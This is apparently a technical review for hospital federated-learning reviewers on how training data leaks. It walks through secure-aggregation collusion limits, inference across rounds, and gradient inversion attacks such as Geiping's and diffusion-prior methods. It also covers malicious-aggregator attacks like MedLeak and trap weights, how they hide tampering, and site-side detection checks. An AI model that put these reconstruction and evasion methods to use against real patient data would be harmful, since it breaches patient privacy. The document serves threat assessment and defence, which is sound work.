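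Combining several hospitals' updates makes them safer to expose than a single hospital's update, but an attacker can still recover training data from the mixture. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026), one curious participant removes its own contribution from a round's average and recovers whole sentences from the others' text. Wilson's attacker recovers images in a similar way. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that tracing a record to its source is hard for a participant who sees only the combined model, whereas the aggregator sees each site's model separately.

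### Collusion when sites can drop out

A secure aggregation protocol that tolerates absent sites can withstand less collusion. In Zhao and Sun's version, each site first sends its update masked with random numbers. The aggregator then announces which sites have responded, and those sites send a second message that lets it remove the masks from the sum.

Suppose six hospitals want the protocol to finish even if only three respond. Any three of them must then hold enough information to unmask a sum. If those three collude with the aggregator, they can unmask the sums for several groups and subtract one from another. Zhao and Sun prove that the minimum number of responding sites must exceed the number of colluding ones. *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts* (2026) finds the equivalent limit for federations without a central server, where the snooping site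 counts as one of the colluders.

The six hospitals must therefore choose between tolerating more outages and withstanding more colluders. If they require five responses, the protocol can in principle withstand four colluding hospitals, but two simultaneous outages stop the round. If they require only three, training continues through three outages, but the protocol withstands only two colluders.

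A hospital that appears absent may also just be sending its update late. Zhao and Sun require the protocol to keep such an update hidden even if it arrives after the aggregator has started treating the hospital as absent, and a reviewer should check that the chosen software meets this requirement.

### What repeated rounds add

Secure aggregation protects each round separately, so an observer can still learn about one participant by comparing rounds. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (Güler et al., 2021) gives the example of three participants, one of whom misses the next round. With the numbers above, the aggregator sees only the total weighted by records, which is 2,000 × 0.8 + 1,000 × 0.4 − 1,000 × 0.2 = 1,800. C then misses the next round because its ethics approval has expired. A and B send 0.78 and 0.41, for a weighted total of 1,970. The aggregator subtracts the second total from the first,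 divides by C's 1,000 records and gets −0.17, close to C's true value of −0.2.

Hospital A can do this too, and because C was absent, it no longer needs B's help. It subtracts its own contribution from both totals, which leaves 200 and 410, and gets −0.21. This is closer than the aggregator's estimate because A knows exactly how much its own update changed, so only B's change adds an error.

The method works only if the remaining sites' updates change little from one round to the next. This could happen, according to So and colleagues, if the model has nearly finished training or if the server sends out the same model twice. Sending the same model twice departs from the protocol, so an honest-but-curious aggregator has to wait until training is nearly finished.

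Temporary absences can also expose a site's contribution. If sites 1 and 2 take part in one round, 2 and 3 in the next, and 1 and 3 in a third, the aggregator can add the first and third totals, subtract the second and halve the result to get site 1's contribution. When the server picks participants at random, So and colleagues find that the number of rounds needed to expose everyone grows only in proportion to the number of participants. They assume the participants are phones. Hospitals that all take part in every round avoid this problem, but every outage, expired approval or withdrawal gives the aggregator a chance to isolate a site's contribution.

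The proposed remedy is to select participants in fixed groups. If six hospitals were grouped into three pairs, the hospitals in each pair would take part or sit out together, so the aggregator could never isolate less than a pair's combined contribution. This slows training because fewer hospitals take part.

Without secure aggregation, the aggregator can also see over many rounds how one hospital responds to different starting points. For example, a hospital training a model with one weight might receive 1.0 in one round and return 2.0, a move of 1.0. In a later round it receives 2.6 and returns 2.8, a move of 0.2. The moves shrink steadily as the starting value rises and would reach zero at 3.0, so the aggregator can work out that 3.0 fits this hospital's own patients best, even though the hospital never sent that number.

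*Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (Diana, Marfoq and colleagues, 2024) proves that this gives the exact answer for linear regression if the hospital uses all its records at every step. The attacker has to observe more rounds than the model has weights, so a risk score with 20 weights would take 21 rounds. The resulting model is fitted to one hospital's patients and is more useful than the shared model for inferring their sensitive attributes. For other kinds of model, the paper relies on an attacker who alters the messages. Encrypting the connection doesn't help against an aggregator, because the aggregator receives the messages in readable form.

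### What old checkpoints make possible

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from partway through training. Someone who has only the final weights cannot compute the update from any round. If they also have the checkpoint from the round before, they can subtract it from the final weights to get the average update for the last round. A set of 200 consecutive checkpoints gives them 199 such averages. They then see almost as much as a site that took part throughout, which can also subtract its own update from each average. Similarly, a hospital that joins in round 150 can compute the average updates from earlier rounds if the aggregator gives it the archived checkpoints.

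The oldest checkpoints are probably the most sensitive. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that stolen gradients from early rounds reveal much more about the training data than those from later rounds, because gradients shrink towards zero as the model learns. A consortium that deletes checkpoints to save storage may keep the first and last, but deleting the first would better protect privacy.

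If the aggregator stores individual updates, a thief who breaks in after training can take everything it received. The aggregator needs each update only until it has computed the average, but investigators may need the updates if problems with the model appear later. One compromise is for each hospital to archive its own updates while the aggregator keeps only a cryptographic hash of each, a short fingerprint that would expose any later change to the file.

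### Releasing weights, scores or labels

The consortium also decides how much access to the model to give people outside it. Releasing the full weights gives the most access, because recipients can compute scores, inspect every intermediate value and calculate gradients. The consortium can't take the weights back if someone later discovers a new attack.

A query service can return scores instead, for example 0.97 for pneumonia and 0.02 for a collapsed lung, without showing the user the model's internals. A service that returns only labels would answer "pneumonia", whether the model was 51% or 99% confident. This gives an attacker less information, but it also withholds information that a radiologist might want in a borderline case. Bai and colleagues also cite membership inference attacks that use only labels. As a compromise, a service can return only the highest few scores or add noise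 to the scores.

These restrictions apply only to outsiders. Each of the six hospitals in the federation has the final weights on its own computers, whatever the public service returns. A single leaked copy would give the public the same access, so a threat model that relies on a label-only service should also record who holds the weights and how they protect them.

### Configuration facts to ask for

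An access table does not distinguish between an update computed from one scan and an update computed from 6,000, so two federations with identical tables can have very different risks. A reviewer should ask for the following facts and check them against the settings each site actually runs.

- Batch size, and the number of records used per round. If a hospital trains on one scan in a round, its update describes one patient. Wilson's main experiments used 16 images per participant, and reconstructions became worse with larger batches and more participants.
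- Local steps, along with the learning rate and training method. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) explains that an update is simply a scaled gradient only after one plain step. Several steps, or a method that carries over momentum from earlier ones, break that link. Wilson's attack got weaker with more local steps when there were many participants, but Shrikanth and colleagues' text attack recovered just as much across 20 combinations of step counts and learning rates. Extra steps may help, but a hospital shouldn't rely on them as its only protection.
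- Normalisation mode. In training mode, the layers use the current batch's statistics, and in inference mode they use fixed ones. It would be natural to expect inference mode to be safer, since it produces no new statistics to leak. Valadi and colleagues found the opposite for one common image model, which resisted reconstruction in training mode and became vulnerable in inference mode. The reviewer needs to know the mode and also whether the running averages leave the site.
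- Logging. Tahera and colleagues warn that badly configured logs can capture medication lists and allergies from the training records. A sample log file from each site is better evidence than a description of the logging policy.
- Retention. The answer should give separate periods for individual updates, shared checkpoints and logs, and name the person who confirms deletion. It should cover backups too, because a nightly backup may keep the early updates long after the aggregator has deleted them.

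## Estimating what an aggregator that follows the rules can reconstruct

An aggregator that obeys the protocol still has everything it needs to attempt gradient inversion. It sent out the weights, so it knows which model the hospital started from, and it received the hospital's update. It doesn't have the scan, but it can guess one and test the guess:

1. Start with an image of random noise, or with something closer, such as an average chest X-ray.
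2. Run the guess through the model as if it were a training record, and compute the update it would have produced.
3. Measure how far this update is from the real one.
4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that brings the two updates closer together.
5. Repeat, often thousands of times, until the mismatch stops shrinking.

Ordinary training keeps the records fixed and adjusts the weights. This search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the record.

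A model with two weights is small enough to invert by hand. Suppose it scores a two-pixel image by multiplying each pixel by 0.5 and adding the results. The hospital's image has pixels of 0.8 and 0.4, so the model gives 0.6. The correct score is 1, so the error is −0.4. If training minimises half the squared error, the gradient for each weight is the error times the pixel, which gives −0.32 and −0.16. An aggregator that guesses 0.5 for both pixels gets −0.25 for both gradients. To move closer to the hospital's gradients, it brightens the first pixel, darkens the second and tries again.

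The search can end at the wrong image. Pixels of 0.533 and 0.267 give a score of 0.4 and an error of −0.6, and the gradient is again −0.32 and −0.16. No amount of computing can determine from this gradient alone which of the two images produced it.

The aggregator can recover the values exactly if the model has one more weight, a constant, starting at zero, that it adds to its score. The gradient for that constant equals the error, −0.4. The aggregator divides the other two gradients, −0.32 and −0.16, by −0.4 and gets 0.8 and 0.4. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) prove in *Inverting Gradients* that this kind of division recovers a single record from any network built entirely of layers like this one, called fully connected layers, provided certain gradients aren't zero. When several records share the gradient, the division returns a weighted mixture of them, as Diana, Xu and colleagues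 (2026) explain in *No More Guessing*. Models for tabular records, such as ages and blood results, often begin with a fully connected layer. Image models rarely do, so their attackers have to search for the record instead of calculating it by division.

### The objective

Most attacks on image models minimise some version of the formula that Geiping and colleagues introduced:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x \in [0,1]^n}\left[\,1 - \frac{\langle g(x),\, g^{*}\rangle}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g^{*}\rVert} + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x)\right]$$

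- $x$ is the guessed image. It has $n$ pixel values, each between 0 and 1.
- $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, the guess that makes the bracket as small as possible.
- $g(x)$ is the gradient that the guess produces, and $g^{*}$ is the one the hospital sent.
- $\langle g(x), g^{*}\rangle$ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. The double bars give a gradient's length.
- $\mathrm{TV}(x)$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is large for noise and small for a smooth picture.
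- $\lambda$ sets how much smoothness counts.

The cosine distance is one minus this fraction. It is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. In the two-pixel example, the first guess has a cosine distance of about 0.05. The measure ignores a gradient's length because length mostly reflects how well the model already fits the record, while direction carries more information about the image.

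Geiping and colleagues tested each part of their reconstruction method on ten small images and a trained ResNet-18, a common image model. They scored the reconstructions by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where higher is better. A PSNR of 20 decibels means a typical pixel error of a tenth of the range from black to white, and 14 decibels means about a fifth. The full method scored 20.1 decibels. Replacing cosine distance with squared distance lowered the score to 15.1, while removing the smoothness term lowered it by only 0.2.

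The formula assumes that the record's label is known. Attackers can often infer the label from the gradients of the model's last layer. In a hospital the label may be the diagnosis, so an update computed from one patient can reveal the diagnosis even if the image search fails.

### From small pictures to chest X-rays

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) first showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that the guess-and-compare search could recover whole pictures almost perfectly. They used squared distance and started from noise. They also used a network with random weights and replaced some of its components with smoother ones. Both choices made the task easier, and a hospital would have little reason to make either.

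Geiping and colleagues attacked trained networks without those concessions. They also tried to recover all 100 small pictures from a single averaged gradient. Most were unrecognisable, but a few were clear enough to identify the object. An average score over a batch can therefore hide one patient whose scan leaked. The reconstructions also tended to exaggerate typical features of their class, such as an owl's large eyes. An X-ray attack with the same tendency might show a typical pneumonia instead of the patient's own.

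In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) tested gradient inversion attacks on medical images. They simulated nine hospitals training a ResNet-18 on chest X-rays for 100 rounds. Eight hospitals had between 8 and 512 images and used batches of four or eight. The ninth had a single image. The attacker started from the average of X-rays in a different public collection.

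An average X-ray already looks a good deal like any patient's X-ray, so the team measured how much the attack added to it:

$$\text{relative leakage} = \frac{S(T,R) - S(T,P)}{S(T,P)}$$

Here $T$ is the patient's scan, $R$ the reconstruction and $P$ the starting image. $S$ is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and equals 1 for identical images. In the paper's example, the starting image already scored 0.37 against the scan. A reconstruction that also scored 0.37 would have a relative leakage of 0, and one that scored 0.74 would have a leakage of 1.

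By this measure, only the hospital with one image leaked data. In late rounds, reconstructions from the other hospitals began to look like real chest X-rays, but the team found none of them in the training data. All the authors worked for NVIDIA, which makes federated learning software, and they concluded that earlier work had probably exaggerated the risk. Their test hospitals were easier targets than most real ones, which strengthens that conclusion for the attack they used. They did not test attacks that use generative models.

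### An attack with a diffusion model

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested a diffusion model in *GradInvDiff*. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then produce a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The team trained theirs on public medical images, excluding the target images. Their threat model assumes an honest-but-curious server.

At each cleaning step, the diffusion model produces a slightly clearer image. The attack adjusts this image five times to reduce the cosine distance between its gradient and the hospital's, then blends the adjusted version with the original. Early on, the adjusted version gets all the weight, which sets the outline. Its weight then falls steadily to zero, so the diffusion model alone fills in the last details.

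The table compares Geiping and colleagues' attack, which has no learned knowledge of medical images, with GradInvDiff. Both attacks target a ResNet-18 with a batch of one image. LPIPS compares images using a neural network's features, and lower scores mean a closer match.

| Images | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 224 × 224 pixels | 15.7 → 16.4 | 0.264 → 0.471 | 0.797 → 0.249 |
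| Liver CT slices, 64 × 64 | 14.2 → 20.7 | 0.382 → 0.711 | 0.655 → 0.298 |
| Blood cells, 64 × 64 | 11.5 → 17.8 | 0.449 → 0.578 | 0.315 → 0.185 |

The liver result is a large improvement on every measure. The chest X-ray results are mixed. LPIPS improved enormously, but the typical pixel error stayed near 15% of the brightness range, and an older diffusion attack did slightly better on PSNR and SSIM. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a known trade-off between looking right and matching the original pixel by pixel. Anyone assessing the threat still has to check whether the sharper detail belongs to the patient.

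The team tested larger batches only on blood cell images. With ResNet-18, PSNR fell from 17.8 for one image to 15.0 for four and 12.9 for eight. The paper calls this stable, but the attack lost most of its advantage at a batch size of eight, since it scored 11.3 on a single image even with the main gradient-matching step switched off. For a single image, the rise from 11.3 to 17.8 with that step on suggests that the gradient supplied real information about the target.

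The paper's reviewers noted that both target models, ResNet-18 and the simpler LeNet, are small. Wang and colleagues replied that they had no room for results on larger models or 3D scans. They also said that their noise test added plain random noise to the gradient, without the full procedure for differential privacy.

### Modern vision models and the feasibility probe

Valadi and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) reach a far more reassuring conclusion. They find reconstruction improbable in modern vision models set up for good performance, even when the hospital trains on one image for one step and the attacker knows the label. Most of them work for Scaleout Systems, a federated learning company, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. But they made a serious effort to break the models, repeating runs, searching widely over attack settings and choosing targets that looked vulnerable.

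At 224 × 224 pixels, only one of five modern classifiers, Swin-T, yielded a partly recognisable reconstruction. Adding a second image to the batch reduced the reconstruction to near-noise. Three object detectors all resisted reconstruction when trained in the usual way.

The exceptions depended heavily on normalisation mode. Suppose one image produces signals of 2, 3 and 4 inside the model and a brighter one produces 3, 4 and 5. In training mode, the normalisation layer subtracts the mean of the current input, so both sets become −1, 0 and 1, and later layers receive the same numbers for both images. In inference mode, it subtracts a fixed mean, say 3, so the first image gives −1, 0 and 1 and the second gives 0, 1 and 2. Training mode also makes the gradient depend on the input in a more complicated way, which makes the search harder.

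An aggregator that receives the running averages can undo some of this by working out the batch's own statistics. That improved the attack on the "pre-activation" version of ResNet-18, which normalises its signals before each main operation. The attack still failed on the standard version, which normalises them afterwards and leaked only in inference mode.

A failed attack might only mean that the attacker searched badly. To separate a bad search from a gradient with nothing to find, Valadi and colleagues built a feasibility probe. It uses the real image, so a hospital can run it but an attacker can't. The probe follows a straight path from noise $x_0$ to the patient's image $x^{*}$:

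$$x(a) = (1-a)\,x_0 + a\,x^{*}$$

At points along the path, the test takes a small step towards the real image and records how much the mismatch falls. It then tries ten random steps of the same size from the same point. The non-specificity rate, $\nu$, is the share of comparisons in which at least one random step reduced the mismatch more, averaged over the first 90% of the path. A rate near 1 means that the mismatch does not guide a search starting from noise towards the patient's image, while a rate near 0 means that the step towards the image is almost always the best of those tried.

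| Detector | ν, training mode | ν, inference mode | Full attack in inference mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 0.97 | 0.00 | Faint but visible structure |
| RetinaNet | 0.88 | 0.68 | Noise |
| DETR | 0.91 | 0.91 | Noise |

The probe needs about 4,000 passes through the model, roughly a tenth of the work of one attack run. But a low rate does not prove that an attack will succeed, since ConvNeXt-T had a rate of 0.01 on small pictures and still resisted. At 224 × 224 pixels the rate was zero for every model, including those that resisted, so the probe can't yet show that a chest X-ray model resists the attack at that image size. The tests also used one target per setting, and the YOLOv8-nano had random weights.

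The broader limits matter more to a hospital. The study does not cover medical images, tabular records, or attackers with learned priors, such as a diffusion model. Valadi and colleagues add that common medical set-ups, with small networks, low resolution and pre-activation designs, resemble the ones they found vulnerable, and that their conclusions should not be applied to these medical set-ups.

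### Why both results can hold

The two papers tested different attackers against mostly different models. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker detailed knowledge of what medical images look like and tested small networks. Valadi and colleagues withheld that knowledge and focused on larger networks trained on everyday photographs. ResNet-18 appears in both papers, but Wang and colleagues don't report its normalisation mode, so even the ResNet-18 results don't contradict each other.

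In the two-pixel example, the images (0.8, 0.4) and (0.533, 0.267) produced the same gradient. An attacker with a prior, such as knowing that real images always have a first pixel above 0.6, can rule out the second. A prior doesn't help if both images are equally realistic. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021) argue in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* that the gradient is often insufficient by itself to reconstruct real pictures, and that a generative model can supply the missing knowledge. They also found that an attacker without suitable images can learn such a model from the gradients of successive rounds.

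Valadi and colleagues started the search from the real image with varying amounts of noise added, as an extreme substitute for a prior. For the models that resisted reconstruction, the result was only as good as the starting point. This is fair evidence that a good starting point can't extract information that the gradient lacks. But a noisy copy of the target isn't a generative model, so the experiment can't show how much a good generative model would achieve.

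Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, count it as a strong assumption that the better-equipped attacker knows the hospital's data distribution. They also found that generative attacks weaken on images unlike those the generator learned from. For chest X-rays the assumption is easy to meet, since anyone can download large public collections. Du and colleagues judge gradient inversion in general to be fragile and easy to defend against. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, presented the opposite view at the same security conference and report high-fidelity reconstructions under a protocol meant to reflect practice. A hospital with an ordinary small X-ray model should therefore not cite Du and colleagues' results as a guarantee of safety.

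### The patient's image or a plausible one

A generator trained on chest X-rays will produce a chest X-ray whatever gradient it receives. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) show several different images with nearly identical gradients. They found that a learned prior narrowed the search but did not guarantee a unique answer. Image restoration has the same problem. *HalluGen* (2025) deliberately creates images that fit the measurements but contain plausible, incorrect structures.

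The attacker usually can't check whether a reconstructed record is correct, because only the hospital has the original. Diana and colleagues (2026) point out that people can judge whether a reconstructed photograph makes sense, but can hardly do so for a row of numbers. An attack that gets 10% of records right is much less useful to someone who can't tell which 10%. The attack can still do harm, for instance if someone attributes an invented finding to a real patient.

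The hospital has the originals, so it can run the test that the attacker can't:

1. Choose scans that the generator has never seen, including some with details it would be unlikely to invent, such as a pacemaker or an old rib fracture.
2. Reconstruct each scan from its own update. Then repeat the attack with an update from a different patient who has the same diagnosis.
3. Compare both results with the original. If the wrong patient's update gives an equally good score, the generator supplied the likeness.
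4. Put the original among, say, 200 similar scans and see whether the reconstruction is closest to it. Chance alone would succeed once in 200 attempts.
5. Repeat from several random starts, and ask a radiologist who hasn't seen the original to describe the findings.
6. Report the worst cases as well as the average.

The fourth step adapts a matching test that Hatamizadeh and colleagues used. Their hospital with one image failed it completely, because the reconstruction could be matched to the right scan. Similarity scores can't replace this test, because a partly recognisable picture can score only slightly higher than faint traces of colour. Valadi and colleagues reported an SSIM of 0.387 for the former, from Swin-T, and 0.343 for the latter, from ConvNeXt-T.

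### Settings that raise or lower the risk

How much local training hinders reconstruction depends on what the hospital trained on. Geiping and colleagues found that taking 100 steps on the same picture did not weaken the attack, while Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that steps over different scans made it much harder. Some risk remains even then, since Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging*, recovered small images from updates that covered several batches and several passes over the data.

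No single batch size is safe in every case. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, call batches of fewer than 32 images unsafe against the strongest attack they tested, whereas a batch of two images was enough to protect Swin-T. The stage of training doesn't reliably predict the risk either. Du and colleagues found that attacks worked only early in training, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues reconstructed their clearest images late in training, from a model that had started with pretrained weights.

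The largest of the three hospitals in the first section's example takes 600 steps over 6,000 records, so a recognisable reconstruction looks unlikely. It becomes more likely if that hospital joins a round with only one newly eligible patient. Reviewers should therefore fill in the checklist for the smallest update that the software allows.

| Setting | Raises the risk | Lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
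| Scans behind one update | One or a handful | Hundreds or more |
| Batch size | One, or a few | 32 or more, confirmed by a test |
| Local training | One step, or repeated steps on the same scan | Many steps over different scans |
| Normalisation | Inference mode, or running averages sent to the aggregator | Training mode, with the averages kept at the hospital |
| Model | Small, pre-activation or adapted to low-resolution images | A standard modern design at its intended resolution |
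| Weights trained | All of them | A small added set, though Badiya and colleagues still recovered images |
| Public images of the same kind | Plentiful, as for chest X-rays | Scarce, or unlike the hospital's own |
| Aggregator's view | Each hospital's update and the current model | Only the sum of many hospitals' updates |

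## Estimating what a party that breaks the rules can extract

An aggregator that follows the protocol can only analyse whatever update a hospital's training produces. A malicious aggregator can also choose the hospital's starting weights so that each scan's contribution stays separate inside the update. Large batches, which protect well against an honest-but-curious aggregator, therefore protect much less against a malicious one.

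### Exact recovery by division

In the previous section, division recovered a two-pixel image exactly, and the same method works for a full-size scan. Each unit in a fully connected layer multiplies every input by a weight, then adds the products and a constant called its bias. For a single record, each weight's gradient is the matching input times an error signal, and the bias's gradient is the error signal alone. The aggregator can therefore calculate each input without a search by dividing the weight's gradient by the bias's gradient.

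When the batch contains several records, the division returns a mixture of them. A malicious aggregator can separate the records in the many networks whose units output zero unless their total is positive, because a record that leaves a unit at zero adds nothing to that unit's gradient. The aggregator makes every unit measure a scan's average brightness and uses the biases to give each unit a different brightness threshold. It also gives all the units equal weights in the next layer so that they receive the same error signals.

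Suppose a hospital trains on three two-pixel scans, and the layer has three units with thresholds of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7.

| Scan | Pixels | Brightness | Error signal | Units above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1, 2 |
| C | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1, 2, 3 |

Unit 1 adds up all three scans, so its weight gradients are 0.29 and 0.35 and its bias gradient is 0.7. Unit 2 adds up only B and C, which gives 0.24, 0.20 and 0.2. The differences are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5. Dividing the first two by the third gives 0.1 and 0.3, which is scan A. In general,

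$$x = \frac{g_w^{(l)} - g_w^{(l+1)}}{g_b^{(l)} - g_b^{(l+1)}}$$

where $g_w^{(l)}$ and $g_b^{(l)}$ are the weight and bias gradients of unit $l$, and $x$ is the only scan whose brightness lies between the thresholds of units $l$ and $l+1$.

If the brightness of two scans falls between the same thresholds, the aggregator gets a blend of them. It therefore uses auxiliary data on how bright such scans usually are to try to set thresholds that spread them evenly. If the thresholds create 100 equally likely bins, each scan in a batch of 100 has about a 37% chance of being alone in its bin, and with 1,000 bins the chance rises to about 91%.

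### MedLeak and the attacks before it

Fowl, Geiping and colleagues introduced this use of brightness thresholds in *Robbing the Fed* (2022). Image models usually have their fully connected layers near the end, where only abstract features remain, so the attack inserts new layers at the front. The attack works even under secure aggregation because it needs only the sum of the updates, but it doesn't reveal which site a recovered image came from.

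*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2022) shows how an aggregator can isolate one site's update. The aggregator sends the victim a normal model and everyone else a model that produces almost zero gradients, so the sum is practically the victim's own update. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that adds no layers to the model. It uses "trap weights", half positive and half negative, to make each unit respond to very few records. In a typical image model, the aggregator must also alter the early layers so that they pass the picture through unchanged.

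In *MedLeak*, Shi, Haque and colleagues (2025) combined the added layers with sending different models to different sites, and tested the attack on medical data. They simulated five sites under secure aggregation, each taking five local training steps. The attacker's auxiliary data was a tenth of the training set, and its targets came from the separate test set. They counted a scan as recovered if its PSNR exceeded 20 decibels and its SSIM exceeded 0.9.

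| Scans | Recovered from 100 | Recovered from 500 | PSNR at 500 | Time at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestMNIST X-rays, 28 × 28 pixels | 100% | 96% | 87 | 1.0 s |
| COVIDx CXR-4 X-rays, 224 × 224 | 95% | 81% | 96 | 9.8 s |
| Brain tumour MRI, 224 × 224 | 96% | 80% | 93 | 8.8 s |

At 87 decibels, the typical pixel error is less than a ten-thousandth of the range from black to white. The diffusion attack in the previous section reached 16.4 decibels on a single chest X-ray. The averages here probably cover only the recovered scans, since SSIM stayed at 0.99 even when the attack failed on a fifth of the scans. The attack ran on one ordinary gaming graphics card. Raising the number of sites from 5 to 25 made no difference, and more local training weakened the attack only slightly.

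For text, the attacker puts the extra layers after the step that turns words into lists of numbers, recovers the numbers and looks up the nearest words. The attack recovered 94% to 97% of the texts when there were 20, each up to 200 or 300 words long. When there were 100, it recovered about 76% in under two seconds. The recovered texts had at most about one wrong word in 190. The texts were medical abstracts, which are tidier than a doctor's notes and don't identify anyone.

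The auxiliary data also came from the same collections as the targets. A real attacker with public X-rays might misjudge how bright a particular hospital's scans are, and more scans would then share bins. Having at least as many bins as scans doesn't guarantee perfect recovery, contrary to what Shi and colleagues state, because two scans of similar brightness can share a bin even when many others are empty.

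The attack also depends on the sites overlooking several signs of tampering. Two extra layers appear at the front of the model. With 1,000 units and scans of 224 × 224 pixels, the first layer has about 50 million weights, which adds 200 megabytes to the download. All its units have identical weights. The sites that are not the target receive thresholds that no scan should exceed, so the added layers pass on the same values for every scan and the model gives every patient the same prediction. Shi and colleagues suggest attacking in the first round, when a randomly initialised model makes useless predictions anyway. This could hide the identical predictions but not the extra layers.

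### An attack that can check its own results

Models for tabular records often begin with a fully connected layer, so an attacker doesn't need to add one. In *No More Guessing*, Diana and colleagues assume a malicious aggregator that alters the weights but not the architecture. The aggregator has no auxiliary data and knows only the permitted range of each input, such as an age between 0 and 120. The sites train on the weights they receive without checking them. The attack therefore belongs in the entry for a malicious aggregator and does not change the estimate for an honest-but-curious one.

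The aggregator again gives the units different thresholds, but it adjusts them from round to round. If the difference between two neighbouring units is zero, no record lies between their thresholds, and the aggregator stops looking there. Otherwise, it adds a threshold in between and changes the last layer at random. This change rescales a single record's contribution without altering the proportions among its entries, but it alters the proportions in a mixture of two records because it affects their error signals differently. The aggregator can therefore tell a single record from a mixture without seeing the originals.

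On US census income data, the attack recovered all 2,048 of a site's records in 11 rounds, with no false ones. An earlier attack had recovered nearly 1,000 records after four rounds, along with about 430 false ones that the attacker couldn't tell from the real ones. In the main tests the site trained on all its records in one step per round, and none of the data was medical. Still, a hospital can't assume that an attacker who controls the weights will be unable to check reconstructed tabular records.

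### Diagnoses from a sum

An aggregator can also recover just the labels, which in a hospital may be diagnoses. *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) alters one batch-normalisation layer so that it outputs a constant regardless of the scan. The aggregator picks a different constant for each site, so it knows what reaches each site's last layer and can separate the sites' contributions to the sum.

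Suppose two hospitals each train on ten scans, and the values reaching the last layer are 1 at hospital A and 3 at hospital B. The aggregator sees only sums. For the pneumonia output, the bias gradients add up to 0.1 and the weight gradients to −0.3. If $a$ and $b$ are the hospitals' own bias gradients, then

$$a + b = 0.1, \qquad a + 3b = -0.3$$

so $a = 0.3$ and $b = -0.2$. A bias gradient equals the average predicted probability minus the true share of scans with that label. If the altered model predicts 0.5 for every scan, 20% of A's scans and 70% of B's show pneumonia, which makes two patients and seven.

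The attack recovered every label count correctly on five collections of everyday images, faces and digits. It works only if each site takes a single training step per round, and it reveals how many scans have each diagnosis but not which ones. If a hospital trains on only one patient in a round, the count reveals that patient's diagnosis.

### What a site can notice

Attackers have tried to make altered models look more normal. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2023) showed that sites could detect all the earlier attacks and then introduced SEER, which trains the altered weights together with a secret decoder instead of setting them by hand. SEER extracts one image per batch, for example the darkest, from batches as large as 512. *FedCVESA* (2026) instead alters the training instructions. The aggregator adds a term to the target site's training objective, so the site's own training gradually writes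 chosen records into the weights.

| Alteration | Evidence a site could find | Check that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| New layers at the front | A longer list of layers and a larger file | Some tests that look only at gradients |
| Hand-set weights in existing layers | Near-identical units, thresholds in perfect order, or filters that copy the picture | A check of the architecture |
| Different models for different sites | Fingerprints that don't match when sites compare them | Any check that one site runs alone on a normal-looking copy |
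| A normalisation layer that outputs a constant | The same prediction for every scan | A comparison with normal gradients |
| Weights trained with a secret decoder | Sudden loss of accuracy on the site's own scans | A search for obvious patterns in the weights |
| A changed training objective | Unfamiliar code or settings | A check of the received weights |

The fourth row shows why the choice of check matters. Wang, Chang and colleagues call their attack stealthy because it changes only 128 numbers and its gradients closely resemble normal ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.98. The similarity for the zero-gradient attack by Pasquini and colleagues was between 0.0002 and 0.06. But running ten different scans through a model that ignores its input would reveal the problem.

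Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested checks that a site can run without changing the protocol. One looks for near-identical units and orderly biases. The others compare the new model with the site's own model from its last round, and raise an alarm if errors on local data jump or gradients shrink sharply. In a simulated federation of ten sites, the checks with standard settings caught all four attacks tested, including SEER, in every configuration.

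The main difficulty with the checks is false alarms. In the worst configuration, they flagged 34% of normal rounds, and more cautious settings lowered this to about 4%. Over 200 rounds, that is still about eight false alarms per hospital, which may lead staff to dismiss a real one. The tests used everyday images and attacks whose designers had not seen these checks. They did not include MedLeak, although the first check is designed to detect the identical units and ordered biases that MedLeak uses.

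Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, go further and argue that these attacks are not a serious threat to practical systems. When standard software loads weights into a model the site already has, it either reports an error for unknown layers or ignores them. Ordinary local training overwrites SEER's carefully trained weights, and SEER needs batch normalisation, which they call outdated.

The argument about loading holds only if the site built the model from its own trusted code. In many federations the aggregator also sends the training program, so it can send one that accepts the extra layers. The argument about batch normalisation doesn't help a hospital that uses an ordinary ResNet-18, because that model contains batch normalisation. Multiple training steps are a better defence against SEER, but they barely weakened MedLeak.

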